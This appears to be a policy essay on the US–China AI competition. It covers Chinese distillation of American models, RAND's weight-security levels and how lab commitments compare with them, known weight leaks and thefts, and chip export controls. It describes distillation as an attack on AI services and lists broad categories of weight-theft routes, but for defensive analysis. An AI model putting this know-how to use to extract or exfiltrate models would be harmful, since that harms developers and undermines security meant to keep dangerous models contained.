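If f is 0.8, skipping a month of testing adds only about six days to the lead, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model suggests that a rival would soon begin copying. The rival would still need time to use what it collected, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes. A developer that only copies can't get ahead of the one it copies, however fast or slowly American developers move.

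Epoch AI guesses that the lead has stayed at several months because the difference in compute has also held steady. If so, the steady lead is not evidence of a copier with a high f.

Delaying a release affects the lead differently from stopping development. Suppose a company keeps a finished model private for six weeks while its researchers go on building the next one, and f is 0.4. The Chinese rival falls 2.4 weeks behind where it would have been, because it has to wait to distill the model. The American lead shrinks by 3.6 weeks when measured by public models, but grows by 2.4 weeks when measured from the model the American company is using internally. Epoch AI lists the ability to withhold models among the limits of distillation, since a developer can keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

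The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, doubts that delaying or restricting American releases would change the competition much. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argues that independent companies such as Moonshot distill because they lack good data, and that losing access would set them back only temporarily. He expects Alibaba, ByteDance and other large firms to suffer less because they have data from their own businesses. The agencies later named Alibaba as well, so his account of who distills needs some correction.

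### Restricting access instead of slowing down

Some supporters of the China competition argument accept that copying is widespread and conclude that the government should stop it so that American companies can move at full speed. The federal government has begun to act against copying. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for a bill on distillation on April 22, 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publicly list those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The day after the vote, the White House promised to work with American companies to identify such campaigns. In July, members of both parties introduced a second bill that would let developers share information about attacks, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.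 The September advisory urged companies to detect suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable.

Enforcement has been more hesitant. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

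If these measures work, they lower f, so each American pause shortens the lead by more, but they also make the lead longer to begin with. If they cut f from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, a six-week pause shortens the lead by 5.4 weeks instead of 3.6. The United States is still further ahead after the pause if the measures add more than 1.8 weeks to the lead. That is a small gain if distillation is worth anything like the months that Epoch AI's guess implies. Limits on access would then leave more room for a pause, so the United States would not have to choose between limiting access and slowing down.

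It is less clear that the measures would work. Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" and that limiting chip sales would do far more. Fedasiuk points out that any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data, so he would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the House bill but says its definition of model extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Such measures also cannot stop the distillation of open-weight models, which anyone may download. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one of these, an OpenAI gpt-oss model.

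Blocking distillation could also backfire. Lambert relays Xu's suggestion that companies used to copying never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off might help the United States at first but strengthen its rivals later. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too much on their method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Xu thinks China could fairly easily build the data industry it lacks, since doing so takes little capital and no rare technology.

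Chips are harder to replace. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

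## Securing model weights against theft

Blocking accounts and altering answers can limit distillation, but neither stops someone from copying the weights. If a Chinese developer obtained the weights of the best American model, the capability gap would close that day, whether it had been four months or eight. Supporters of the China competition argument therefore have more reason to want weight security than any other part of a safety framework, even if it slows American companies down.

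Stealing a model's weights wouldn't give the thief everything its developer has. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that running a stolen model is "not that difficult" but that using it to develop the next one is much harder, because its makers optimized it for their own machines. The thief would also need enough chips to run it for many users, and Chinese companies are short of them. But stolen weights remove the main limits on distillation, because a thief can see the probability of every possible next token and continue reinforcement learning on the stolen model itself.

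### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, is the standard reference. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees and armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop.

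| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
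| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ in how highly a state prioritizes stealing the weights. RAND describes the attackers at SL4 as able to mount more than 100 operations a year at that level, whereas a state mounts only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

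Companies haven't always met the lower levels either. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data makes model weights take longer to steal. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be a 2.8-terabyte file. A thief could copy it in about six hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 26 days at ten megabits per second. A low limit might not disrupt ordinary use, because a typical answer to a user is only a few kilobytes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought companies could impose them with little harm to legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and severely disruptive.

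They disagreed even more about what it takes to stop a state. Some considered SL3 enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced attackers. So a company that reaches SL4 can't be sure it has the protection that level is meant to provide.

### What the companies have promised

The table compares the three largest developers' commitments with RAND's security levels. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the 2025 editions of their frameworks, and either company may have changed the details since.

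| Framework | Ability that triggers the measure | Security promised or recommended | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | At least the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 | SL3, without its protection against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing rare experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons | The same protections, applied to more uses | SL4, only as a recommendation to the whole industry |
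| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research on extreme security, and monitoring of all critical development work | SL4, only as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | OpenAI's own list of security controls | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A stricter standard that OpenAI had yet to define | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantial help with weapons or hacking | Recommended controls | SL2 |
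| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Sharply speeding up AI research | Recommended controls | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automating AI research | Recommended controls | SL4 |

None of the three promises SL5. Google DeepMind's security levels are easy to compare with RAND's. Under them, a model that could help with a biological weapon would need only SL2, which RAND doesn't expect to stop a determined employee, let alone a state.

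Anthropic has published the fullest record of how its commitments changed. In October 2024 it dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, because they hadn't reached harmful capability thresholds. Sixteen months later it accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Its framework addressed catastrophic risks, so it gave Anthropic little reason to guard a model that was too weak to help build a weapon but still worth copying.

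On May 14, 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that the standard had to withstand. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic said the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for getting around the filters than from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out.

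This is a reasonable argument about terrorists. It doesn't work for the competition with China, where one employee and one government are enough.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped committing to reach SL4 on its own. GovAI explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, reports that the company also cited RAND's finding that no developer could yet withstand attacks by the strongest states, and concluded that it might be impossible to meet the higher levels alone. Concern about competition thus helped weaken a commitment meant to protect the model from theft by rivals.

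Anthropic's policy still recommends securing model weights, and the company says developers should match that security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or countries that joined such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If China did not join, developers would need roughly Security Level 4 (SL4) at minimum. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the naming of SL4 and the advice to guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

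### The threshold arrives before the security

Anthropic recommends SL4 once AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), drew partly on private company data. METR found the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

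Five days later, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on the progress it expected from future models and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold by itself.

By Anthropic's own reckoning, then, frontier developers at this stage should have security roughly in line with SL4. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027, nearly eight months after the filing, for achieving a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. The company can revise these public goals, and in October 2026 it added the physical security of data centers to the list because it was building more of its own.

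Anthropic has also postponed work on the most extreme measures. It planned to simulate, at a very small scale, how its researchers would work on isolated networks, and to have a preliminary estimate of the costs by May 15, 2026. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same staff could work on more ordinary improvements first. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the company's early doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and begun using some of the controls, but it had not focused on the accompanying physical protections.

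Delaying the project to fix ordinary weaknesses was probably sensible. RAND advises companies to get one security level working before spending heavily on the next, since strong protection for one copy of the weights doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. But it also says a company with only a few years to reach a high level should start the slowest measures early.

### Proven thefts and suspected ones

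The clearest proven case involving China is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between 2022 and 2023 he copied thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account while setting up an AI company in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The documents described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers but did not include model weights.

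Weights have leaked, though without any known Chinese involvement. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. According to RAND, one of these leaks, and arguably both, irreversibly released a model that was among the most capable of its time.

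The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of how the company designed its technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

China is more strongly suspected in a failed attack on OpenAI. In October 2024 the company said that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees emails carrying malicious software, and that its defenses had stopped them. Nobody has tested OpenAI's attribution in court.

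No Chinese developer obtained the weights of a closed American model in any of these cases. This is only limited reassurance, because RAND notes that sophisticated intruders usually go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Chinese models' results on private tests are somewhat better evidence against theft, because a company running stolen weights should not score months behind their owner. But a government could steal a model and keep it for its own use.

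Ding's case also shows that securing a model's weights leaves the techniques behind it exposed. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the earlier method to these techniques and found 44 ways to steal them. A company can keep its weights in one guarded place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A company could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose much of its lead this way.

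### What stronger security costs

Every security level limits researchers' freedom somewhat. Under the controls Anthropic planned for ASL-3, employees would lose standing access to the weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm it on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The company also planned to put fake weights in its systems to expose intruders.

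Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. Others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Better tools can reduce the conflict, because most researchers need to run experiments on a model but don't need to copy its weights.

Security measures disrupt work much more when they must stop a state. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the levels below it, and it may require companies to change how they set up data centers. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Some of these measures could take years to put in place. Neither RAND nor Anthropic has published a figure for the research time lost, though Anthropic has been running workloads in its prototypes to measure it.

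Without that figure, one can still ask how much security work would have to achieve to be worth a delay. G is again the lead and d the delay, here the development time lost to the work. Let p be the chance of theft without the work and q the chance with it. If theft wipes out the whole lead and the rival inherits none of the delay, the expected lead is (1 − p)G without the work and (1 − q)(G − d) with it. The work pays for itself when:

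p − q > (1 − q) × d/G

If theft would erase a developer's whole lead, the reduction in the chance of theft needed to justify security work is at most the delay divided by the lead. With a seven-month lead, two weeks of security work is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by about seven percentage points, and six weeks is worthwhile if the cut is about 20 points. With a four-month lead, the thresholds are about 11 and 34 points. They roughly double if theft would erase only half the lead because the thief lacks chips and know-how.

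These standards are high for a company that thinks theft is unlikely, but low for one that expects a determined state to try. They also give supporters of the competition argument a reason to consider how a company would use a pause. Anthropic spent part of its six-week delay fixing security problems, which may have offset some of the lead it lost by making theft less likely.

Companies need not do all of this work themselves. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping states from stealing the best models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves as they improve at cyberdefense. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, arguing that the country's strategic position depends on it. A first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

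### Whether China needs to steal

Scott Alexander argued that safety rules might help America compete partly by improving security, since the measures that contain a hostile AI in a data center also protect it from Chinese spies. He pointed to SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. Rohit Krishnan of Strange Loop Canon replied that this matters to the race only as far as Chinese progress depends on espionage or stolen weights, which "definitely does not seem to be the case." He added that companies already protect files worth billions of dollars.

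The public record supports Krishnan about the past, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have published strong models that outsiders can explain without theft of weights. His point is weaker for future models, because the reward for stealing a model grows with what it can do. A state might not risk exposing its best hacking tools for a slightly better chatbot, but it might for a system that doubles the pace of research. According to *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, the weights of such systems will be among the most sought-after resources in the world. One reader replied that SL4 would then be too weak, because it is meant to stop a state's routine operations and stealing these weights would be a top priority.

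Chinese developers' current ability to build models without stolen weights is a poor guide to the value of security. If they are only weeks behind American developers, they would gain little from theft. Security matters more if the American lead is eight months, or if AI research is about to speed up.

Krishnan doesn't use his objection to oppose security. He answers "Sure" to the question of whether companies should strengthen it. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for removing regulation to win the race, also told agencies to help developers guard their technology against hackers and insiders, but it imposed no duty on companies. Vance, Cruz and Johnson made no exception for security in their remarks against regulation. The ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House passed in May 2025 also made no exception, and it would probably have blocked SB 53's clause on weights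 along with the rest of the law.

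## Export controls as the alternative to weaker safeguards

Better security can stop a rival from stealing a finished model, but the rival can still build its own if it has enough chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can get. Several writers argue that these limits do far more to protect the American lead than safeguards do to shrink it.

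### From chip to model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to export chips above certain performance thresholds. It mainly uses total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and its successor, the H100, about 15,800. The B300, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 60,000. For chips with the most performance for their area, the license requirement starts at 1,600.

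A company with fewer chips trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. It also runs fewer experiments, which may hurt it more, because frontier developers probably spend most of their computing power on research rather than on training the models they release.

China could get around a chip ban by making its own chips, so Washington and its allies also restrict exports of the machines and memory that chipmakers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it can't legally sell them to China. Without them, Chinese factories struggle to make usable chips. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips come out usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

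A model's ability depends less closely on compute than compute depends on chips. A developer with few chips can distill from a stronger model or find methods that need less compute, as DeepSeek did.

### Smuggling, renting and stockpiles

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. According to Epoch AI, CNAS had thought the volume was low in late 2023 but expected it to grow. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that April. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he believed smuggling was going on.

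A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysian or Thai data centers and use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Blackwell chips. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the site that the training may have happened abroad.

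Export controls have less effect on stockpiles, because the rules came too late to prevent them. Through 2024, Huawei reportedly had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly make 2.9 million processors for its Ascend chips. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, these equal about 290,000 B300s in computing power. Huawei also stockpiled Korean memory chips before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. Every Huawei AI chip that outsiders are known to have taken apart contained these foreign parts.

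### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long trend toward tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules, closing off the H800 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 |
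| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
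| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the stronger H200, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | BIS sets terms for H200 licenses |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and sales to five more countries |

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one generation behind Blackwell. BIS reviews applications to export it to China case by case and caps exports at half of American sales. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the cap at about 890,000 chips.

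In July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the Nvidia H200 chips approved for export to China had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was part of the reason, since it did not let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent until August, and then only one license at a time. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

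In November 2026 Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. He denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. While he was out, the company stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

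The rule that took effect on November 19 is the first serious attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 200 B300s or 760 H100s. The limit would make it hard to train a frontier model in one place, but DeepSeek could have finished V3's final training run on 760 H100s in about five months. A company could also spread its work over several data centers that aren't linked. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

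The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

So as of December 5, 2026, Washington will consider licenses for the H200 but does not allow Blackwell sales to China, and Nvidia is selling neither there. Congress may soon make the Blackwell ban a law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill:

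- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules.

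In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump will have to sign almost anything attached to the defense bill because he wants the military spending.

### The projections for 2026

In October 2025, when the administration was considering sales of a Blackwell chip called the B30A, the Institute for Progress projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. The United States would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and its partners would get the rest. If supply is fixed, so that each chip sent to China is one that others can't buy, the American advantage is:

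advantage = 0.75 × (6.89 million − s) / (167,000 + s)

America's advantage depends on how many of its chips reach China. If none do, the advantage is 31 times. In the smuggling scenario, 4% of American chips get through, the share the institute calculated for 2024 from the CNAS estimate. That cuts the advantage to between 11 and 12 times, which Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rounded to ten. If Nvidia could sell the B30A freely and China bought 45% of its output, the advantage would be about twofold.

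The ratio is sensitive because China makes so few chips. Leaking just 2.4% of American production would double China's supply and halve the advantage.

The figure of 31 is uncertain. When the Institute for Progress repeated the calculation for the H200, it estimated an advantage of 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling. The result depends on whether one measures Blackwell chips on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, since they handle 4-bit numbers much faster. Unrestricted H200 sales would have cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

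Later evidence supports the estimate of Chinese production, but it supports some of the other assumptions less well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei and still gives it only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. The institute's figure for all of China is also about 4%.

The twofold scenario did not happen. The administration kept Blackwell chips out of China, and Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in its third quarter. The institute lists one H200 at $40,000 to $55,000, so those sales amount to at most 60,000 chips. By the institute's method, they would reduce a 31-fold advantage to about 28-fold.

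The projection's biggest omission is rented compute, because it counts chips by where they are sold and not by who uses them. Technopolis News cites critics who trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. If that share of Nvidia's 2026 chips served Chinese companies, the advantage would be about five times. The critics' estimate may well be too high, but rented chips could matter more than the licensed sales that Congress has debated for a year.

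### Compared with the cost of safety rules

Alexander claims that chip sales matter far more than safety laws, which add 1–2% to costs. The table converts this comparison into months, using his estimate that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. Because the measured lead is closer to seven months, the table also shows the result if a tenfold advantage gives only that much.

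| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in added compute | Lead lost if tenfold is worth 1–2 years | Lead lost if tenfold is worth 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | none | none |
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 30 times | 3–6 days | 2 days |
| Smuggling of 4% | 11–12 times | 5–11 months | 3 months |
| Nvidia sells 26% of its chips to China | 3–4 times | 11–23 months | 6–7 months |
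| Nvidia sells 45% of its chips to China | about 2 times | 13–30 months | 8–9 months |

The estimates in months are rough. They treat one year's new chips as each country's entire stock, so the real losses would build up more slowly. The institute put the American advantage in existing AI supercomputers at about fivefold in late 2025, half of Alexander's figure. But the ratio between the rows doesn't depend on how many months of lead a tenfold advantage gives. In either column, smuggling reduces the lead by about 50 times as much as the safety rules do.

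Alexander calls the damage from chip sales "orders of magnitude worse than any safety regulation". That is true of laws like SB 53, but not of the longest voluntary delays. Under the seven-month conversion, smuggling reduces the American lead by as much as two pauses the length of Anthropic's. A developer that paused for six weeks with every new model would lose more time than that by its third model.

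### Amodei after DeepSeek, and Anthropic in the Senate

Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that export controls had not failed, although many commentators had concluded otherwise after DeepSeek released R1. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old, at close to the cost expected from that trend. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had reached the expected cost first.

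When training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training bigger models, so demand for chips doesn't fall. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems; otherwise, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead.

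He also argued that the chips DeepSeek already had showed that the controls were working and adapting as Washington closed loopholes. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, of which some were legal, some had shipped before a ban, and some had probably been smuggled. Without the controls, he thought, it would probably have had only top-of-the-line H100s. He also thought a million chips would be much harder to hide than tens of thousands.

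This last point has held up less well. A 4% smuggling rate in 2026 would come to about a million H100s' worth of computing power, though that is an extrapolation from 2024 and nobody has shown that so many chips were smuggled. But a Chinese company can also use large numbers of chips without hiding a shipment by renting them abroad, which the essay did not anticipate as a main route.

Anthropic made the case for export controls to Congress in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), testimony that its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025. He called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Compute was the one resource in which China clearly lagged. He conceded that it was ahead in others, having added more than 400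 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that it trains far more scientists and engineers.

Chhabra urged the government to refuse licenses for H200-class chips and to close the remote-access loophole. Six days later, Trump approved H200 exports. Chhabra thought controls on chipmaking machines offered the most durable leverage, because a buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but can't easily reproduce the machines.

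Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals were short of chips. It also gives up business by barring companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using Claude anywhere in the world. Its testimony did not discuss whether safeguards would shrink the lead over China. Amodei's later plan does connect the two, since companies could use their lead to proceed more cautiously, and tighter controls would extend that lead.

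### The case against the controls

Some opponents argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They say Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, whose engineers then learn faster. Chinese experts predicted this in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). But the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes one camp in China's debate that wants to buy the most advanced American chips, because it thinks Chinese AI would otherwise fall far behind.

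The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei is limited by production rather than demand, and that Beijing will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows China to buy. Beijing's actions since then fit the second point. The government discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and turned away most H200s in 2026, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says it prefers to build demand for domestic chips. If so, allowing H200 sales would have done little to hold Huawei back, but banning them wouldn't have denied China much either.

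How much this objection matters depends on how long the competition lasts. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates, on assumptions generous to Huawei, that even if the company made five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, its computing power would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's. Alexander expects China to solve its shortage in the 2030s. Someone who thinks the next two or three years will be decisive can accept a stronger Huawei later, but this is much harder for anyone who, like Arbel and Tokson, thinks the competition has no end point.

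Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China's market "is a disservice to our country". In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A company that builds on Nvidia's chips writes software for them, which makes it costly to switch. The November rule could also lead customers outside China, in Singapore or Malaysia, to turn to other suppliers. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year.

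Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia while Huang was out, told investors that orders for newer chips would make up for the loss. This weakens the revenue argument as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, because another customer buys each chip that China doesn't get. Huang also testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He and supporters of controls therefore agree that quantity matters, but disagree about how many chips China can have before the American advantage is too small.

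The controls may also make it harder for the two governments to agree on anything, including a shared slowdown. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's report of that title (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China can retaliate because it licenses exports of the rare earths and magnets that American factories need. But the controls also give Washington something to offer in a negotiation, which it would lose by lifting them in advance.

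### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Alexander accuses some of the loudest opponents of safety rules of inconsistency, because they warn that rules would help China win yet favor selling China the chips it needs most. His main example is David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who opposed safety regulation and, according to the New York Times, questioned the consensus in Washington that selling AI chips abroad would hurt the United States. Trump is open to the same charge, since he approved sales of the H200 chip to China in December 2025 and said nine months later that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

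Those who favor selling chips to China make several arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chhabra replied that the Communist Party accepts only other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. Others say that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander asks whether they would then welcome safety rules a hundred times stricter, since those would make chips scarcer for American engineers too. He also argues that people who favor sales to keep the American lead modest and avoid alarming Beijing can't object to safety rules for shrinking that lead.

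The administration's answer is more reasonable. A White House adviser said in October 2025 that it would approve only weaker chips, in quantities that preserve the American advantage. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so the cap of 890,000 H200s equals about 235,000 B300s. By the institute's method and smuggling rate, selling the full cap would have cut the American advantage from nearly 12 times to about eight. That is still a large advantage, but on the seven-month conversion the sales would have shortened the American lead by about 1.3 months, almost as much as Anthropic's six-week pause. An official who accepts that loss needs a reason other than lost lead time to call the pause reckless.

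If winning means that most of the world uses American technology, it is consistent to oppose both safety rules and export controls, because both hinder American sales. Huang's first principle comes close to this view. But this position no longer aims to protect the lead in capability. Its supporters would have to show that customers switch to Chinese models while an American company spends a month on testing, which is a different claim from the one Vance and Cruz made.

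The charge also applies to fewer people than it did in 2025. In the Senate hearing, Republican senator Jim Banks pressed Huang about the $5 million he said Nvidia had spent lobbying against an earlier chip bill. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that", referring to profiting at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Mike Johnson, who opposes a moratorium on AI development because of China, said in November that consensus was growing in Congress for limiting chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence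 Technology*, 2026). Bessent, who has warned most starkly about losing to China, leads the Treasury.

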